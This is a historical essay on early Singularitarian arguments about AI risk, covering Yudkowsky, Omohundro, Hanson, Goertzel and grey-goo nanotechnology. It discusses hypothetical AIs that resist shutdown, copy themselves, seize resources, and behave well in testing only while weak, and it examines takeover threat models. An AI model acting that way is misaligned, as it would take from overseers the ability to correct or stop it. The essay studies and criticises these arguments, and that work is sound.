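Worley's FAQ, which uses the same vocabulary of Friendly AI and Sysops, combines the new worry about unsafe AI with the old aim of hastening the Singularity. Worley conceded that if anyone built a Singularity-capable AI at the time of writing, the chances of its being unfriendly, dumb or evil were "all very high". He expected those chances to fall significantly within a few years, as Friendly AI became a reality. But he denied that the danger was a reason for delay, arguing that research would bring the Singularity both closer and under safer conditions, and that every year it came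 sooner would save millions of lives. He wanted it "as soon as possible and as safely as possible", and he asked frightened readers to help develop safe versions of the technology rather than obstruct the work.

His premises fit badly with his conclusion. Yudkowsky put the world's deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year, just under 1% of the six billion people then alive. If a friendly superintelligence would end death, and we count only people already living, a year's delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Worley expected the risk to fall by much more than that in only a few years. His best defence is that the risk falls only because people continue the research. That may be true, but it requires that the people closest to building an AI are also the ones working on its safety.

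Worley also misjudged which failures were easy to avoid. He described a dumb AI that is told to love its creator and turns the universe into copies of him, but called this a minor concern that any serious project would easily avoid. He thought the real issue was an evil AI that takes everything for its own use. Within a couple of years Yudkowsky had come to think almost the opposite, that an AI did not need to be evil to be dangerous and that an intelligent one could pursue a stupid goal very well.

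### The error as Yudkowsky later saw it

Yudkowsky's September 2008 posts describe how his old position weakened slowly and then collapsed. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he explained that treating Friendly AI as a contingency plan let him reconsider his views on morality little by little. He later thought this had been far too slow. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and patch his old plan each time instead of dropping it.

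The collapse came from a science fiction story that he never finished. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), the plot involved a mindless device that uses a physical effect to force a particular outcome, arranging earlier events so that they lead to it. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and the device gave him a third thing to compare. All three narrow the future to a small range of possible outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

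The word "goal" had misled him because it suggests somebody who wants things and might therefore reflect, feel torn, or realise that her goals are unworthy. An optimization process needs only a model that links actions to outcomes and a rule for ranking the outcomes. If the rule changes, the same process will steer the world toward a different outcome just as skilfully. A superintelligence could fill the universe with paperclips, and more intelligence would only help it make more.

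He then realized that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing. As far as the design made sense, it would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. This is roughly what one would expect from a machine instructed only to prepare for a purpose it has not yet found.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had overgeneralised. A commenter called Roko objected that human minds do not maximise any fixed ranking of outcomes, and that it would be dangerous to commit to building a superintelligence that does. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of humans. The objection does not refute his main point, because he had been proposing to build whatever kind of powerful AI worked first, and that plan fails if even one kind can pursue a worthless goal.

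### Where the later account differs from the earlier texts

In his 1998 reply to Bostrom, Yudkowsky described many ways the Singularity could go wrong, including fates worse than extinction, and blamed them on human meddling with the machine's values. Yet in 2008 he remembered his earlier self as a technophile who had been unable to imagine it going wrong.

He also wrote that he had never quite admitted that his 1997 design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". The word "pointlessly" matters because he had discussed extinction openly since 1996 and, in the Principles, was willing to accept it. But he had assumed that a superintelligence would kill everyone only for a good reason, or in a universe where nothing mattered anyway. In 2002 he learned that it might do so for no good reason in a universe where human lives did matter, at least to humans.

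Yudkowsky later recalled that in 2001 he recommended Friendly AI "just to be sure", without knowing whether a superintelligence could really pursue something as empty as paperclips. He was probably too hard on himself. *Creating Friendly AI*, published that year, already describes the solar system being turned into computers, and it treats the design of goals as a problem on which everything depends. Only he could say how real the danger felt to him at the time.

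The dates are also uncertain. Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the order of events and could not bear to reread his old work to check. A commenter who had followed the debate thought the change had mostly happened about a year before the date Yudkowsky gave. But in *Singularity Fun Theory* (January 2002), an essay on whether eternal life would be boring, Yudkowsky still allowed that there might be an objective morality that would make the whole discussion of fun irrelevant. This fits his own date somewhat better.

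He credited the insight to his story, although Bostrom had told him four years earlier that knowing what is good is different from wanting to do it. He had read that argument and answered it at length, but it seems to have persuaded him only after he worked it out for himself.

### From building an AI to solving the goal problem

Yudkowsky's plans changed more slowly than his opinions. In 1999 he wanted an open-source "Manhattan Project" that would try every promising approach to AI at once. By 2001 he had dropped that idea, but he still meant the Institute to start coding as soon as it had the money. In late 2002, as he recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he decided that he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready to write code." He found this hard because it lost him status among AI researchers, who respected people who had a program or at least said they could write one with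 funding.

Yudkowsky still planned to build an AI, and that remained the Institute's official purpose, but he now put the problem of its goals first. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he updated his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at, and remarked that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name for it (Yudkowsky, 2004). In a 2007 talk, he said he worked on keeping goals stable in self-modifying AI, so that people could build one and "have some idea of what will happen as a result".

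Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, called this plan risky in the comments under Yudkowsky's post in 2008. He argued that someone working on friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought friendliness was the harder problem and would take longer to solve than the first powerful AI would take to build, so a small group that insisted on solving it first, with fewer methods open to it, would probably lose the race and have no effect on the outcome.

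Yudkowsky answered that friendliness is not a module to add to a finished AI, because doing the right thing "is the AI". He saw work on friendliness as work on AI that excludes unstable designs. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there is no point in being first to build a machine that kills everyone.

Carl Shulman took a position between them. He accepted that a careful team might rightly cut some precautions to beat a reckless one, but warned that people use this argument in a biased way. In an invented example, the rival's AI would end in disaster 90% of the time and the careful team's AI 30% of the time, but the careful team has only a 20% chance of finishing first, so the overall risk is 78%. If hurrying raises the team's chance of finishing first to 80% and its own failure rate to 50%, the overall risk falls to 58%, and the team should hurry. But if a hurried AI fails 95%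 of the time, the overall risk rises to 94%. Yudkowsky believed that an AI built without a full understanding of its goals was almost certain to fail, and on that assumption hurrying would not help.

He was still at the theoretical stage five years later. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he told Karnofsky that the plan was to find people who could map all the remaining theoretical problems, and the money to pay them. His own next task was to write up some of the unsolved problems right away, and he thought he might post the first draft on Facebook.

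## Why did they think a self-improving AI could destroy humanity?

By 2008 the Singularitarians had argued that a self-improving AI could destroy humanity without being evil or having any feelings about people. Most of their argument is in two texts. One is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter Yudkowsky wrote for the Oxford collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In his draft, Yudkowsky (2006) said he was relying on his own analysis because, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite". The other is *The Basic AI Drives*, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) posted online shortly before its publication in February 2008.

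Together they contain an argument with six premises:

1. An AI can improve its own design.
2. The gains may compound quickly.
3. Greater intelligence brings power over the world.
4. An AI's goals do not become humane by themselves.
5. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and to resist changes to itself.
6. If the first such AI goes wrong, people may get no second try.

The full conclusion depends on all of these claims. For example, someone who rejects only the second can still think AI is dangerous, but would expect years of smaller accidents to learn from.

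### A machine that designs better machines

The first premise comes from I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes Good's conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The Singularity Institute later devoted itself to the problem of meeting that condition.

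Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. By his definition, the first machine is a better engineer than any human, but that does not guarantee that the next machine will be much better or arrive any sooner. The first machine might find one improvement and then nothing more for thirty years.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI would differ from everything else that improves itself because it could rewrite the very part of itself that does the improving. People learn, and one discovery helps with the next, but nobody has rewritten the human brain, which is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. Natural selection improves animals and plants, but the process is still blind and slow, although sex sped it up.

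The contrast is less sharp than he made it. For decades, engineers had been using each generation of computers to design the next, with the computers doing a growing share of the work. So a loop of this kind already existed, though it still depended on people. Forethought's analysis uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. Yudkowsky was talking about the far end, where people are no longer involved and the loop runs at machine speed.

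In a March 2008 talk in Memphis, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that almost any task would give an AI a motive to rewrite itself, because more efficient algorithms would help it do better at that task for the rest of its existence. He did not think designers could prevent this with barriers, because an intelligent system would treat a barrier as one more problem to solve. If they gave the system a revulsion to changing its own code, it could build other programs to do the forbidden computing, or add a new layer on top of the old code and rewrite that layer instead.

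He called self-improvement "a force of nature" and pointed to the $8 billion that people were spending on it every year. This is not the best evidence, because although the self-help industry shows that people want to improve themselves, their repeat purchases suggest that they often don't succeed.

### How fast the gains could compound

Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction depends on one number, the ratio *k* of the gain from each round of improvement to the gain from the round before. If the first improvement is worth 1, the gains are 1, *k*, *k*², *k*³ and so on. When *k* is below 1, they add up to a finite total *T*. Multiplying every term by *k* gives the same series without its first term, so *kT* = *T* − 1, and therefore *T* = 1/(1 − *k*). When *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

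| *k* | Gain in the fiftieth further round | Total gain if the rounds never stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost nothing | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 117 | no limit |

An increase from 0.5 to 0.9 only lets the process get further before it dies out, but the smaller increase from 0.99 to 1 keeps it from dying out at all.

Yudkowsky's historical example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, one of Yudkowsky's blog posts, explains that in a reactor *k* is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another atom. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. His team finished layer 57 on the night of 1 December 1942, and the next day they slowly withdrew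 the last control rod until the reaction sustained itself.

They let *k* rise only to 1.0006. At 0.9994, each initial fission would have led to about 1,700 in all, and then the chain would have ended. At 1.0006, the reaction doubled about every 1,150 rounds. A round took about a tenth of a second on average, so the pile's output doubled every two minutes, which left Fermi plenty of time to shut it down. But the average was that long only because a few neutrons emerge several seconds late. If the pile could have kept going without them, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

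Yudkowsky drew two lessons from this. First, the speed of research is a poor guide to the speed of the thing researched. Nine years before Fermi's experiment, the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine", and the pile took a long time to build, but once it was ready it ran on the timescale of neutrons. Second, behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden change in the ingredients. Fermi's team had been adding layers to the pile at a steady pace.

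Both lessons are sound, but they show only that an AI could behave like the pile. Fermi could measure *k* as the pile grew and predict the layer at which it would pass 1, but nobody could measure *k* for an AI, or even define a unit of improvement.

The model also has a fixed *k*. If *k* instead starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 each round, because the easy improvements are made first, the gains grow for five rounds. An observer in the third round would think an explosion was under way, but the gains later level off and then shrink to nothing, for a total of about 27.

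*Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong discussion ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion of intelligence), includes the argument that a program that is already 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice, however clever the programmer. In practice, the gains shrink as the programmer moves from choosing the right algorithm to adjusting details. After that, progress has to come from better hardware. This is a good objection if the AI only tidies up its own code. It is weaker if the AI finds a different way of thinking, because nobody knows how far the first design would be from the best possible one.

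Bostrom later allowed the rate of improvement to change. In his model, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises for an online reading group, the rate depends on "optimization power" (the amount of skilled effort applied) and "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve further). Effort rises as the AI starts to contribute, and he thought recalcitrance would probably fall too, so he considered a fast or medium takeoff likely. This model describes the problem better, but it requires estimating two unknown quantities instead of one.

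The model also omits time. Even at *k* = 1.1, if each round takes five years because somebody has to build a chip factory, fifty further gains take 250 years.

The model also leaves out the human researchers, who would keep working after the AI had started. If they contribute a gain of 1 in every round, and each round's gain leads to a further 0.9 in the next, progress settles at 10 per round. That is ten times as fast as they could manage alone, but it is not an explosion, because the gains would shrink towards zero without them. There is therefore a large middle range between fizzling out and exploding, in which AI speeds up research enormously and human beings remain necessary.

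Yudkowsky's second argument for a sudden jump came from human evolution. A human has about three times as much brain and six times as much prefrontal cortex as a chimpanzee. Evolutionary pressure did not suddenly increase, yet humans went from caves to skyscrapers in very little time by evolutionary standards. He added that people misjudge the scale of intelligence by putting the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale that starts with amoebas, the two are almost at the same point, and an AI might cross the gap between them in a month.

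He claimed more than these arguments supported. He wrote that sharp jumps were "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability", while admitting that he had no precise calculation from a confirmed theory. He also repeated his old advice to assume the worst, and added that assuming large jumps discourages people from building AIs they do not understand. Neither point is evidence that a jump will happen, though both give designers reason to prepare for one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing later for the Institute in an academic collection, said more carefully that an intelligence explosion "may" follow human-level AI.

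### From intelligence to power

Yudkowsky thought people underestimated the danger from a machine that was very good at designing machines but confined to a room. In his view, the word "intelligence" made them think of a professor, who may be poor and socially awkward. He wanted them to think instead of the difference between humans and other animals, such as chimpanzees. He remarked that the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun sounds sensible but overlooks the fact that intelligence produced guns. Social skill and leadership also come from the brain.

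He also argued that an AI could think far faster than people. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and he thought physics allowed a brain a million times as fast. Such a mind could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. People and their tools would seem extremely slow to it, so it would first look for a faster way to act on the world. He sketched how it might use mail-order proteins to develop nanotechnology in about a week, but he admitted that he did not know what a smarter mind would actually do.

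The comparison with animals shows that intelligence can eventually bring enormous power, but not that one mind can gain it in a week. Humans took many thousands of years to get from sharp stones to guns, with vast numbers of people trying things and copying whatever worked. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a post on LessWrong, made the related complaint that believers treated intelligence as a black box that produces an endless supply of new things. Even a clever mind has to search for what nobody knows, and some of that search involves experiments that can't be rushed.

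Yudkowsky would answer that a fast mind wastes fewer experiments and looks for ones it can do quickly. That is plausible, but he supported it with a scenario, not an estimate of how much of science and engineering can be sped up by thinking alone. Of the six premises, this one therefore relied most on analogy.

### Why the goals would not fix themselves

Yudkowsky had changed his mind about morality and intelligence by this time, and he now attacked both the optimists and the pessimists for inferring what an AI will do from what it could do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, he wrote, but it does not follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The same objection applies to the claim that AI will cure diseases and the claim that it will wipe people out.

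*Creating Friendly AI* had warned that people fill gaps in their understanding of an AI by picturing a human mind, often without noticing. The psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil had tested people who firmly believed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. When they retold stories about God, they had him finish one job before starting the next. Another group heard the stories with a supercomputer called Uncomp in place of God and made the same mistake, though less often.

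Yudkowsky compared the range of possible minds to a huge map on which all of humanity is a tiny dot. Two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia, so nobody can predict what an AI will do just from knowing that it is intelligent.

An AI also would not correct bad goals just because it could edit them. He observed that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently does not want people to die. The Singularitarians' main source of hope was that an AI with good goals would keep them for the same reason, but an AI with bad goals would also have that reason to keep them.

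He divided the ways of getting the goals wrong into two kinds. In a philosophical failure, the builders make the AI they meant to make, but it is the wrong thing to build. In his example, a team is sure that communism (or libertarianism, or any other system) will make people happy, so they program an AI to bring it in. If they are mistaken, the AI carries on anyway, because they gave it the goal of bringing in communism instead of making people happy.

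In a technical failure, the program does something other than what its builders think it does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an old story, which he warned might not be true, about an army project to train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network classified the researchers' photographs perfectly but did no better than chance in the army's tests. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise clouds.

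He applied this to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted AIs to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language and then work to increase it. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiling faces only by doing things people like. Once it is powerful enough, it might cover the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. It would know that nobody had intended this, but that wouldn't stop it unless its builders had made it care what they intended.

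Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tanks did not apply to reinforcement learning in general. He had already replaced his proposal with one in which the AI learns from human agreement to recognize happiness. This would get rid of the tiny smiles, but it raises a new question about how a powerful AI might obtain that agreement.

Even people who doubted the danger often accepted this premise. When Yudkowsky later challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which step of the argument he rejected, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but said the rest of that step had too much jargon for him to judge.

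But saying that an AI won't automatically be nice is a modest claim. The map of possible minds shows that an AI could have almost any goal, though its builders won't pick a point on it at random. They will use human data, test what they make, and throw away whatever fails. To argue that an AI would probably have bad goals, Yudkowsky needed a claim about the builders. He thought they would keep adding algorithms that worked, without understanding the whole system, and vaguely trust that the result would be friendly. That was a reasonable description of much AI research, but he didn't estimate how often such an AI would turn out badly, or how badly.

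### The chess robot and the off switch

Omohundro argued that the details of an AI's goal matter less than one would hope, because very different goals lead to some of the same behaviour. He predicted that without careful design, even a seemingly harmless chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

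Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. A system with several goals needs a way to weigh them, and he turned to economics for one. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If she will pay a dollar for each move to a city she prefers, she can spend three dollars, end up where she started, and be willing to do it again. A theorem shows that the way to avoid all such traps is to act as if you were giving each outcome a score, using what is called a utility function, and maximising the average score, weighted by how likely you think each outcome is.

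Competition pushes people and animals toward this kind of consistency, but only where rivals exploit their inconsistencies. A self-improving AI could look for its own flaws before anyone exploited them. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to become more and more like the perfectly rational agents in economics textbooks, whatever their original design.

A system that scores futures by how much good chess they contain will give a low score to a future in which someone has changed the system to prefer checkers, so it has a reason to protect its scoring rule. It plays no chess while switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. More matter, energy and computing time allow more and better chess, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its scoring rule gives no weight to who owns them. Yudkowsky made the same point in a sentence that became famous among Singularitarians, writing that the AI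 "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but has another use for your atoms.

Omohundro listed three exceptions to the rule that a system will protect its goals. One is a strange system whose goal is to have a different goal. Another is a system so short of memory that it deletes the parts of its goals it never expects to need. In the third, which came from Carl Shulman, a system might give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and let its enemies know so that they leave it alone.

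He also discussed the worry that an AI would cheat. If the robot's goal is to increase the number in its "games won" register, it can change the number without playing chess, but that wouldn't help if its goal were to win real games. He presented this as a matter of wording the goal carefully, although much of the difficulty lies in writing a goal that refers to the real world.

The theorem constrains how a system's preferences fit together, but not what they are about. A perfectly consistent machine could prefer, above everything else, to stop when someone presses the switch. The problem arises when a machine's goals leave out the switch. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for exceptions, as it describes a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His conclusion is best read as a warning about what happens if the designers do nothing to counteract the drives.

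Another objection is that the chess robot is the wrong example. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on an academic blog, argued that a program's goals have meaning only within the space it searches. A chess program chooses among legal moves, and "disable the plug" is not a legal move. This is correct about the chess programs of 2008, but the objection does not apply to a machine built to act in the open world, where it has to plan around plugs and people. Omohundro had limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems, but he also said it applied to every design at the conference, which made his claim easy to misunderstand.

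In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that he had expected people to agree and start working out how to design safe systems. His nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, but some audience members stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him.

### No second try

The sixth premise explains why a failure could end humanity rather than just be a bad accident. Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky thought that the first AI to pass a certain threshold might determine everything that came after it. Programmers can change an AI's code freely during development, but once it is much smarter than they are, they can change it only if it lets them. An AI with the wrong goals would have the reasons Omohundro described to refuse.

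Testing might not reveal the problem in time. An AI could behave well while it was weak only because good behaviour was then the best way to achieve its goals. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at the Institute repeated this warning in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary of their case.

The claim that there would be no second try has little independent support. It depends on the AI's growth being fast and happening inside a single project. If an AI took ten years to become dangerous, other people would see it happening, build rivals and shut it down, but they might not if it took a week.

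Yudkowsky knew this, and said that if sharp jumps did not happen, people could switch to a plan for making most AIs friendly instead of the first AI. He thought it safer to prepare for fast growth, the harder case, because that work would still be useful if growth was slow, while a plan designed for slow growth would fail completely if growth was fast. This is a good argument for some people to prepare for fast growth, but a less convincing one for everyone to do so, because a group that spends years preparing for it may have no influence on the AIs that other people are building in the meantime.

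### Hanson's doubts about a single winner

Robin Hanson focused on the idea of a single project pulling far ahead. He did not find sudden change absurd. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects his 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors for money. It has a set of tools that can each help improve the others. It plans to improve them in secret until they are far better than anything else in the world, then suddenly start taking over one industry after another. Most investors would turn the company down, and Hanson wanted to know what made an AI project so different.

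He also cited the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that developed the computer mouse and many of the ways people now use a screen. Engelbart intended the team's tools to make it better at inventing tools. His ideas changed the whole computer industry, but his team took over neither the industry nor the world.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. They helped with writing and organising, but people still did the hard thinking with brains that the tools could not improve. If tools make a tenth of the work instantaneous, the whole job goes only 11% faster. An AI that improved the thinking itself would speed up the other nine tenths.

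Hanson's larger argument came from economic history. He estimated that the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size could shorten the doubling time to weeks or months. He thought the most likely cause was uploads, which people could copy as easily as software.

So Hanson expected something at least as strange as many Singularitarians did, but he expected most of the world to take part in it. Britain industrialised first and grew rich, but other countries followed because they could buy its machines, hire its engineers and copy its ideas. He thought AI would spread in the same way, because a capable AI would need many separate insights and a huge store of knowledge, and teams that shared and traded these would beat a team that worked alone.

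Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could trade much. A company can buy a machine from a rival, but two AIs with different designs might have no more use for each other's thoughts than a person has for a spare bat brain. He also objected to Hanson's use of historical growth rates. They all came from economies run by human brains of roughly constant quality, so they could not be used to predict what happens when that quality starts to rise.

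Hanson replied that abstract ideas such as "recursion" or "optimization power" are easy to invent, and that people should first test them on familiar cases, where they can see whether they work. Economists had tested their ideas about growth on a great deal of history, while Yudkowsky was applying his to the one case that had none. But Hanson's own position has a similar weakness, because it predicts a third jump in the growth rate from only two past ones.

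Hanson and Yudkowsky ended their debate in December 2008 without agreement. Hanson described the view he rejected as the belief that a single AI could grow, within a few weeks and mostly by its own efforts, from weak and unnoticed to powerful enough to take over the world, with no stage at which others might notice and destroy it. He did not think Yudkowsky had given good enough reasons to expect that.

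Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about it again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Both lost votes, so the debate seems mainly to have made people less sure.

Two years later, Yudkowsky wrote a long report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which he introduced in *New report* as a more coherent successor to the debate. The central question was now what returns a mind gets from investing in its own intelligence, and whether, when it reinvests them, "this process die[s] out or blow[s] up". He had not changed his own expectation, but he hoped economists would help to answer the question and work out the value of *k*.

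### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel had a more personal reason to examine the argument, because he was still trying to build a general AI and former colleagues at the Institute apparently believed that he would kill everyone if he succeeded. In October 2010 he published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which IEET, a technoprogressive think tank, also carried. He was friendly about the Institute and said how much he had enjoyed the Summits. He described the Scary Idea as the claim that anyone who built an advanced AI without a provably friendly design was "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race".

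Goertzel agreed that advanced AI carried serious risks. His complaint was about "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and according to the excerpts in *Ben Goertzel*, a LessWrong thread on the essay, he had never seen "a clear logical argument" for the idea. He offered to revise the essay if someone sent him one. In the meantime he put together his own version, with four steps:

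- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI whose values were only roughly human might soon lose all respect for them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless the AI was provably friendly at the start, a hard takeoff would probably end in a mind that did not respect humanity's right to exist.

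He found the first step plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might tend to bring some fellow feeling. He doubted the others. Human values had changed a great deal over the centuries and survived, so he thought them fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but expected AI to approach it gradually, with a machine obviously as intelligent as a clever human appearing well beforehand. He did not know the odds for the last step, and thought people would learn them by experimenting with early AIs. He was more worried about nasty humans getting hold of those early AIs.

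One reply on LessWrong was that he had misunderstood what "fragile" meant. The main fear was that giving an AI even roughly human values is very hard, and that most AI builders underestimate this and settle for something crude. The possibility that an AI would start with roughly human values and then drift away from them was a lesser concern. This is a fair correction, and it makes his point about history less relevant, because human values survived all those centuries in human beings, who start out with most of what they need to have those values.

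Another commenter pointed out that an AI designing its own successor would face the same choice between speed and safety as its makers. Checking the successor more thoroughly makes a mistake less likely, but it takes time. The drift Goertzel described might therefore be a danger at every stage, even if the first AI was as good as anyone could wish.

Goertzel also complained that nobody explained what "provably" meant, since a mathematical proof applies to the real world only through assumptions that might be false. Yudkowsky's chapter contains a partial answer. He described how engineers check a chip with 155 million transistors, using a formal proof that a simple program can verify line by line, and suggested that an AI might check changes to its own code in a similar way. Such a proof could show that a change preserves the AI's goals, but not that those goals are good.

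Goertzel was about half right in his main complaint. Omohundro had made a clear argument that harmless-sounding goals can lead to harmful behaviour, in a conference volume that Goertzel co-edited. Yudkowsky had argued at length that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, and had given reasons to think that an AI could improve itself and that intelligence brings power. But neither had shown that an AI's growth would probably be fast, that it would probably happen inside one project, or that careful builders without a proof would nearly always get the goals wrong. The claim that disaster was "highly likely" depended on all three of these ideas, which the Singularitarians had good reasons to take seriously but mostly assumed were true.

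In January 2012 Goertzel discussed the matter with Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) opens with a list of points they seemed to agree on, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course. Goertzel thought it almost obvious that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, but he still intended to build the AI and to learn how to make it safe along the way.

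## Why did they rank nanotechnology beside AI?

Singularitarians ranked molecular nanotechnology beside AI because both seemed able to start small, grow extremely fast and kill everyone. Few other dangers met all three conditions. At a July 2008 conference on global catastrophes in Oxford, one speaker estimated that a full nuclear war would immediately kill 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians. The journalist Ronald Bailey, who attended, reported in Reason's *The End of Humanity* that the speakers did not expect even such a war to end the human species, but thought that self-improving AI or nanotechnology could.

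Each danger could also lead to the other. A superintelligence might develop nanotechnology and use it against people, as in Yudkowsky's story about mail-order proteins. Nanotechnology might produce computers so powerful that somebody could create a superintelligence by accident, without understanding it.

The nanotechnology disaster people feared changed over time. In 1986 Drexler warned of an accident with self-copying machines. By 2004 he thought worrying about such an accident had become a distraction, and the people who studied the subject most closely worried more about war.

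### Drexler's replicator

Drexler described his assembler in *Engines of Creation* (1986), in a passage that Freitas and Merkle (2004) reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. It would look like a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A polymer tape would carry instructions as a pattern of bumps, and a mechanism would read them to move the arm and change the tool at its tip. Conveyors would bring in small groups of atoms, and the arm would press each group into place, where it would bond chemically to the unfinished product. Drexler allowed about a million atoms for all this, enough for ten thousand moving parts of a hundred atoms each.

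He expected the assembler to be fast because it would be small. An arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can move back and forth about fifty million times as quickly, so a million movements a second would be slow for it, like a person moving an arm once a minute. Some enzymes already process almost a million molecules a second.

A replicator, an assembler that copies itself, needs more parts, including several arms, chemical processors and a simple computer. Drexler estimated that it would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

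Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying at 1,000 seconds each. Every replicator copies itself in each round, so the number doubles each time and reaches 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. If only the first replicator made copies, it would make 36.

They would still be hard to see. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the whole population would weigh just over a milligram. After thirty more rounds, or another eight hours and twenty minutes, it would weigh about a tonne and a half.

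A replicator in a bottle stops copying itself when the chemicals run out, but Drexler feared replicators that could feed on the living world. He imagined artificial plants crowding out real ones, and tough artificial bacteria that would spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnology enthusiasts called this the grey goo problem, though Drexler noted that the replicators need not be grey or gooey.

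### Could it happen by accident?

Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to quantify the warning in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), a post to the Extropians' list, Hal Finney complained that the title was opaque but thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had lacked them.

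Freitas estimated that the simplest machine able to do this would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the copying, one machine and its copies could convert all the world's living matter in about two hours. He then examined what would slow it.

Distance would do little to slow the replicators. Drifting on the wind from a single site, they would need about a month to cover the Earth, but an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut this to 40 minutes. Scarce materials would slow them more. The designs of the time used so much sulphur that each copy might take up to 41 times as long to build, because the machine would have to wait for more sulphur.

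Heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas assumed that the conversion would release about 100 million joules per kilogram, and that the world contains about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter. Converting all of it would release 5 × 10²³ joules, roughly as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in a month. Replicators that released that energy in two hours would burn up the plants they were consuming.

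Slower replicators would give off the same heat over a longer period, so halving the extra warming would roughly double the time they needed. Freitas calculated that a conversion slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take about 20 months. He thought this was near the smallest rise that climatologists would notice immediately. But below a rate of somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year, plants might grow back faster than the machines ate them.

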